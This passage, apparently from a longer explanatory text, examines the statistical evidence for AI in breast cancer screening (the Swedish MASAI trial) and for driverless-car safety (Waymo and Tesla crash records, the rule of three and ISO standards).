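Measuring how often doctors miss a disease when they work with a program takes far more patients than the MRI studies had. A Swedish trial of breast screening had more than 100,000. Most earlier research had used stored mammograms (X-rays of the breast), with conflicting results. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, published in *Nature* in 2020, described a program that outperformed all six radiologists in a reading test. But a review by Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, found that 34 of 36 programs were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. Five smaller studies favoured the programs, but France's Institut national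 du cancer notes in its summary of the review that these were laboratory tests at high risk of bias. They included 1,086 women, of whom 520 had cancer, a far higher proportion than in ordinary screening.

Tests on stored images also cannot measure how radiologists will respond to a program's advice. Clinics in the United States had used an older kind of detection software for more than 70% of screening examinations, but a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and over 300,000 patients found that it did not improve the radiologists' performance, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*.

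### How the trial worked

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites, and 172 opted out. A computer assigned the other 105,934 at random to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination, as is usual in Europe.

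In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On examinations that scored 8 or higher, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the images without the marks. The program flagged the examinations with the very highest scores, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

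The program never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. Its score determined how many radiologists would read the images, and they could see the score. Hernström and colleagues intended it to make radiologists search harder when the risk was high and be less quick to raise an alarm when it was low. The danger is automation bias, because a low score may lead the only reader to miss the same cancer that the program missed.

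Sixteen radiologists took part. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so the results do not depend on one group having better readers.

The radiologists did 44% less reading in the group with the program, yet found 29% more cancers (338 against 262). They often overruled the program, recalling only 38.9% of the women with the special flag. The developers had set the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would get a 10, but in the trial only 7.2% did, which reduced the number of second readings. At another clinic, more than a tenth could get a 10, which would add to the work.

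Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Diagnosing one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into the surrounding tissue, and 23 were still confined to the place where they started. Low-grade confined cancers cause the most concern about overdiagnosis, and each group had only three. Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest grade increased most, from 67 to 100, so some overdiagnosis remains possible.

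### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Counting these cancers reveals mistakes that may not show up in a test on stored images. If everyone who looked at an image missed the tumour, and nobody checked on the woman later, the test set would list her as healthy. A program that also missed the tumour would then be marked correct. The MASAI team followed the women for at least two years and used the cancer registry to find tumours that screening had missed.

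Interval cancers also matter because they tend to be aggressive. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science (*'A second set of eyes'*) that the rate of interval cancers is a very good substitute for breast cancer mortality. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers, because others are invisible on the mammogram or start growing after it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). At that rate, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's standard group would have been visible to a radiologist who knew the outcome.

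Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The table combines these results with the earlier ones and with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With the program | Standard reading |
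|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. It was 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%, in the group with the program and 73.8% in the standard group. The standard group's rate is not unusually low, since *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites rates of about 70% to 72% for Germany's screening programme, which also uses two readers.

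The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. If the group with the program had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

Adding both kinds of cancer gives 420 in the group with the program and 355 in the standard group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. The most likely reason for most of the difference is that the program helped radiologists find tumours early, while similar tumours in the standard group were still undiscovered after two years. Overdiagnosis would produce the same pattern. The next round of screening could help distinguish the two explanations, because early detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the program group.

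### Why "12% fewer" is not established

MASAI mainly tested whether screening would get worse if radiologists did much less of the reading. In this kind of study, called a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything beyond that margin. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20.

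The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The program therefore passed, though not by much.

Showing that the program reduces interval cancers would be harder, because the whole confidence interval would have to lie below 1. It actually runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Two counts of about this size typically differ by around 10 by chance alone, and these differ by 11. Lund University nevertheless announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presented the 12% reduction as an achievement of the program. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

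The trial's best single estimate is a 12% reduction, which may be real. But a new trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction of that size. The reported 27% fall in aggressive types of interval cancer is also uncertain, because it is based on 43 cases against 59.

### Most recalls are false alarms

A specificity of 98.5% sounds as if false alarms should be rare, and for any one healthy woman they are. Among the women who are recalled, they are the usual outcome. The share of recalled women who have cancer is

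sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of all screened women who have cancer, called the base rate. Suppose 8 women in every 1,000 have cancer, which is close to the 7.9 per 1,000 in MASAI's group with the program. Screening 100,000 women then gives these results:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 644 | 1,488 |
| Cleared | 156 | 97,712 |

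Of the 2,132 recalls, 1,488 (70%) are false alarms. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 124 to 1, so wrongly recalling 1.5% of healthy women produces more recalls than detecting 80.5% of the cancers. With the standard group's sensitivity of 73.8%, false alarms would make up 72% of recalls. In MASAI itself, they made up 70% with the program and 74% without it, because the standard group had fewer known cancers.

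Because few of the women screened have cancer, even a small drop in specificity causes many more false alarms. If it fell by one point to 97.5%, another 992 healthy women would face further tests and worry. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of programs working alone and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. At those rates, screening the same 100,000 women would find 586 cancers and cause about 7,500 false alarms, which would make up 93% of all recalls. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more cancers. This is a strong reason to keep radiologists in charge of recalls.

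### Would it work in another programme?

MASAI tested one program with X-ray machines from one manufacturer, in a country where radiologists recall few women. All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. Sensitivity was higher with the program across age groups and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see, it was 71.1% with the program and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). But the trial did not record race or ethnicity, and the program may have done poorly in a group that nobody thought to check, like the patients without chest drains.

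The result also does not automatically apply to later versions of the same program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on stored mammograms. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1% with the older version. It did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, giving 44.5% of them a score of 10, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

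Other large studies also found more cancers with software, but they do not establish how large the gain would be elsewhere. The largest, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 463,094 women in Germany. It did not assign them at random, so differences between the groups could account for some of its result. Ciurescu and colleagues combined it with four other non-randomised studies and found that detection rose by 22% (confidence interval 8% to 37%). In three trials with stronger designs, including MASAI, detection rose by 13% on average, but the interval ran from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The reviewers warn that hidden differences between groups would produce this pattern of clearer gains in the weaker designs.

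Some of the variation probably comes from how clinics use the software. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist and a program found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. In the Swedish study, the program sent suspicious cases to a meeting of two radiologists instead of guiding the first reading.

The programs' accuracy also varies from place to place. Across 14 studies, the average AUC of programs working alone was 0.89, but Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that it could be from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. They advise each screening programme to test the software on its own images before using it. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce such software, according to Lund University.

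### What happens to the radiologists' own skill

Doctors who get used to a program may become worse at working without it. The clearest warning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. Software can mark these growths on the screen, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors, ranks colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. But Polish researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software before and after they began using it for other patients, and the share in which they found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

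The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier. Still, a fall of that size could cancel much of the software's benefit whenever a doctor has to work without it.

MASAI was not designed to test whether working with the program makes radiologists worse at unaided reading. The same radiologists read for both groups, so such a loss of skill would have reduced the number of cancers found in the standard group and made the program look better by comparison. There is no sign of a large effect, since the standard group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,033 women in the trial and 5.0 per 1,000 in the trial as a whole. But the trial enrolled women for only 20 months, and the radiologists were still practising unaided reading on the standard group throughout.

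Radiologists still need to be able to read examinations without a program's help, because programs break down. In MASAI, software failures left 342 examinations, about 1 in 155, without a score, and radiologists read them in the standard way. A clinic could check whether its radiologists are keeping this skill by regularly giving them examinations without scores or marks, including some from women who later turned out to have cancer.

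## Driverless cars: showing that failures are rare enough

The Swedish trial needed more than 100,000 women because few of them had cancer. Fatal crashes are far rarer. People in the United States drive roughly 92 million miles for every road death, so a driverless car could be much more dangerous than a human driver and still cover millions of miles without killing anyone.

A driverless car's cameras produce a stream of pictures, called frames, and its software has to find the vehicles, people and signals in each one. At 10 frames a second, that is 36,000 frames an hour, so a network that is right on 99.9% of them gets 36 wrong every hour.

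### From wrong frames to crashes

Most of those 36 errors are harmless. Mistaking a parked van for a lorry rarely matters. If the network misses a pedestrian in a single frame, software that tracks objects from one frame to the next can treat the person as still there, because somebody walking moves only about 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

A long run of errors is more dangerous. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene in the same light, so whatever misled the network in one will probably mislead it in the next. If errors were independent, the chance that ten particular frames in a row were all wrong would be 0.001¹⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰. Suppose instead that after a wrong frame, the next is also wrong 90% of the time. The 36 errors then come in runs that average ten frames, and about 1.4 runs an hour last a second or longer. In one second, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 metres.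 The accuracy per frame is 99.9% in both cases, so it isn't enough to work out how often the car will be in danger.

### The rule of three

A more direct method is to drive the car and count failures. Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without one. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

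(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 trials without a failure. The rule applies only to independent trials, so it can't be used on 3,000 consecutive video frames, which show only five minutes of one drive.

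Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths, with each mile as a trial. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

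If one death occurs, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 and the fleet needs about 435 million miles. With two deaths, it becomes 6.3 and the fleet needs about 578 million. Showing that the cars are safer than people can take far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, a fleet would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of confirming it. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. The human rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match it.

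The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, so strictly, the mile count restarts at zero with each new software version. The driverless taxi company Waymo added about 50 million miles between its last two reports, which run to March and June 2026. At that pace, a single version would need more than 16 months to collect 275 million miles. A developer can argue that old miles still count because most of the software is the same, but even a small change can introduce a new fault.

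### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

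| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only on charts. The crash counts and intervals in the table were calculated from its published figures. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human crash rates as exact.

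The reductions vary by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88.

Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but at least one person died in a crash during those miles. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car struck him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

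The main independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% if the human rate is exact. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, where the sample was small.

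### Is the comparison fair?

The study's 64 Waymo crashes are enough to establish a difference this large, though too few to settle the results for individual cities. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the study compares a few dozen Waymo crashes with millions of human ones, but that imbalance matters little because almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

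A better objection is that the human drivers used for comparison include drunk and distracted people and owners of old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles, so newer cars explain little of the gap. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers because, as Waymo points out, nobody records how many miles they drive.

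Waymo's taxis may also drive on different roads from human drivers. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Injuries are less likely at lower speeds, whoever is driving. Waymo's adjustment for location should remove some of this difference, but it does not cover the time of day. Human crash rates are higher at night, so if the taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, this omission makes Waymo look worse than it should.

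Waymo's cars also often drive with nobody inside who could be injured. In California, nearly half their miles carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they opened fell by as much as injury crashes did. Both this and the 93% fall in crashes that injured pedestrians are good answers. The correction for unreported injuries does not explain the result either, because the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it.

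Federal rules require crash reports, and the reports are public, so company authorship is less of a problem than it might seem. But companies do not have to publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the whole industry. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University warns that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures. A low crash rate can hide types of situations that the cars handle badly, just as average accuracy can hide a model's poor performance on one group of patients.

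### Stopped school buses and blinded cameras

School buses are such a group. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district knew of 20 cases by December 2025. Crash statistics would not include these cases unless a car hit something.

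The school bus violations had different causes. After an incident in Atlanta, Waymo said that its car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. Waymo's recall document, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, describes a fault in decision-making. A car could stop correctly, then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on, with all its sensors working. The recall covered software from the August 20, 2025 release, which suggests that an update had introduced the fault.

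In January 2026, a driverless car in Austin stopped, and its software prompted a remote assistant to say whether a nearby vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The software referred a doubtful image to a person, as a selective classifier should, but the person gave the wrong answer.

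The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026 because most of the school bus safety violations had happened after the company's fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

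NHTSA's findings on Tesla concern perception more directly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a camera-only driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. NHTSA is examining nine crashes, one of them fatal to a pedestrian, in which sun glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's analysis that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact, and it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected one. Tesla later updated the software that detects poor visibility, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Training on artificial fog can make a network more accurate in fog, but the car also needs to recognise when its cameras' view is too poor to rely on.

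### Evidence beyond test miles

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained that a clean record proves little by itself. If an assessor starts with no evidence and treats every failure rate as equally likely, then after t miles without a failure, the chance of driving another s miles without one is t/(t + s). By this formula, a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has only an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. A stronger claim needs prior evidence, such as an analysis of the design or the record of a similar system.

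Conservative Bayesian methods add this evidence cautiously. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as a probability θ that the death rate is no higher than a. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than the human rate b is at least

θe^(−an) / (θe^(−an) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

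If the assessor starts out 90% sure that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human one, about 76 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate. If the assessor starts out only 50% sure, it takes about 300 million miles, more than the rule of three requires. The assessor therefore has to justify the 90%, because the smaller number of miles depends on it.

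Using several sensors can also reduce the risk if they fail at different times. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in a million obstacles. But suppose most of the misses happen in fog. If there is fog 1% of the time, and each sensor misses 9% of obstacles in fog and 0.01% otherwise, each still misses about 1 in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same obstacle about once in 12,000.

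Waymo combines cameras, radar and laser scanners, while Tesla stopped using radar in 2021. Elon Musk argued that radar had become a source of noise and that people drive with their eyes. Radar works much better than cameras in fog and glare, so the crashes that NHTSA is examining weaken his argument. But extra sensors produce conflicting readings that the software has to resolve. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, it will miss fewer obstacles but brake unnecessarily more often. Real emergencies, like cancers in screening, are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber them. Extra sensors also don't help when the fault lies in a later decision, as it did with the school buses.

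Simulation lets developers repeat dangerous situations that a car seldom meets. The overall crash rate is then

crashes per mile = Σ (times a situation occurs per mile) × (chance of a crash in it)

If another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the system crashes in 1 of every 1,000 such simulations, this situation adds one crash per 100 million miles. The accuracy of the calculation depends on the list of situations, their estimated frequencies and the realism of the simulated images. Simulation can still reveal a bad system quickly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. They estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

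Developers can also restrict where and when a car drives. These limits are called its operational design domain. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites. With such limits, testing has to cover fewer conditions, but a good record on dry city streets is weak evidence of safety in snow or on freeways. The car must also detect when conditions go outside the limits, for example when fog arrives during a trip.

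### What the safety standards require

Three international documents cover most of what a developer has to show about a learned perception component. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken camera or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design is not good enough, for example when a network has not learned to recognise a person in a wheelchair. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both standards to AI.

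Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer derives requirements for the network from what the whole car must do safely. For a pedestrian detector, a requirement might limit how often it can miss a person within braking distance for more than half a second, by day and by night. The developer then has to show that the training and test data cover those conditions, investigate why errors happen, and add safeguards elsewhere in the car for the errors that remain. The developer uses this work to argue that the risk is acceptable, and has to keep checking that argument against what happens on the road.

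None of the three documents sets a minimum accuracy for the network. The developer has to work out how many errors of each kind the rest of the car can tolerate.
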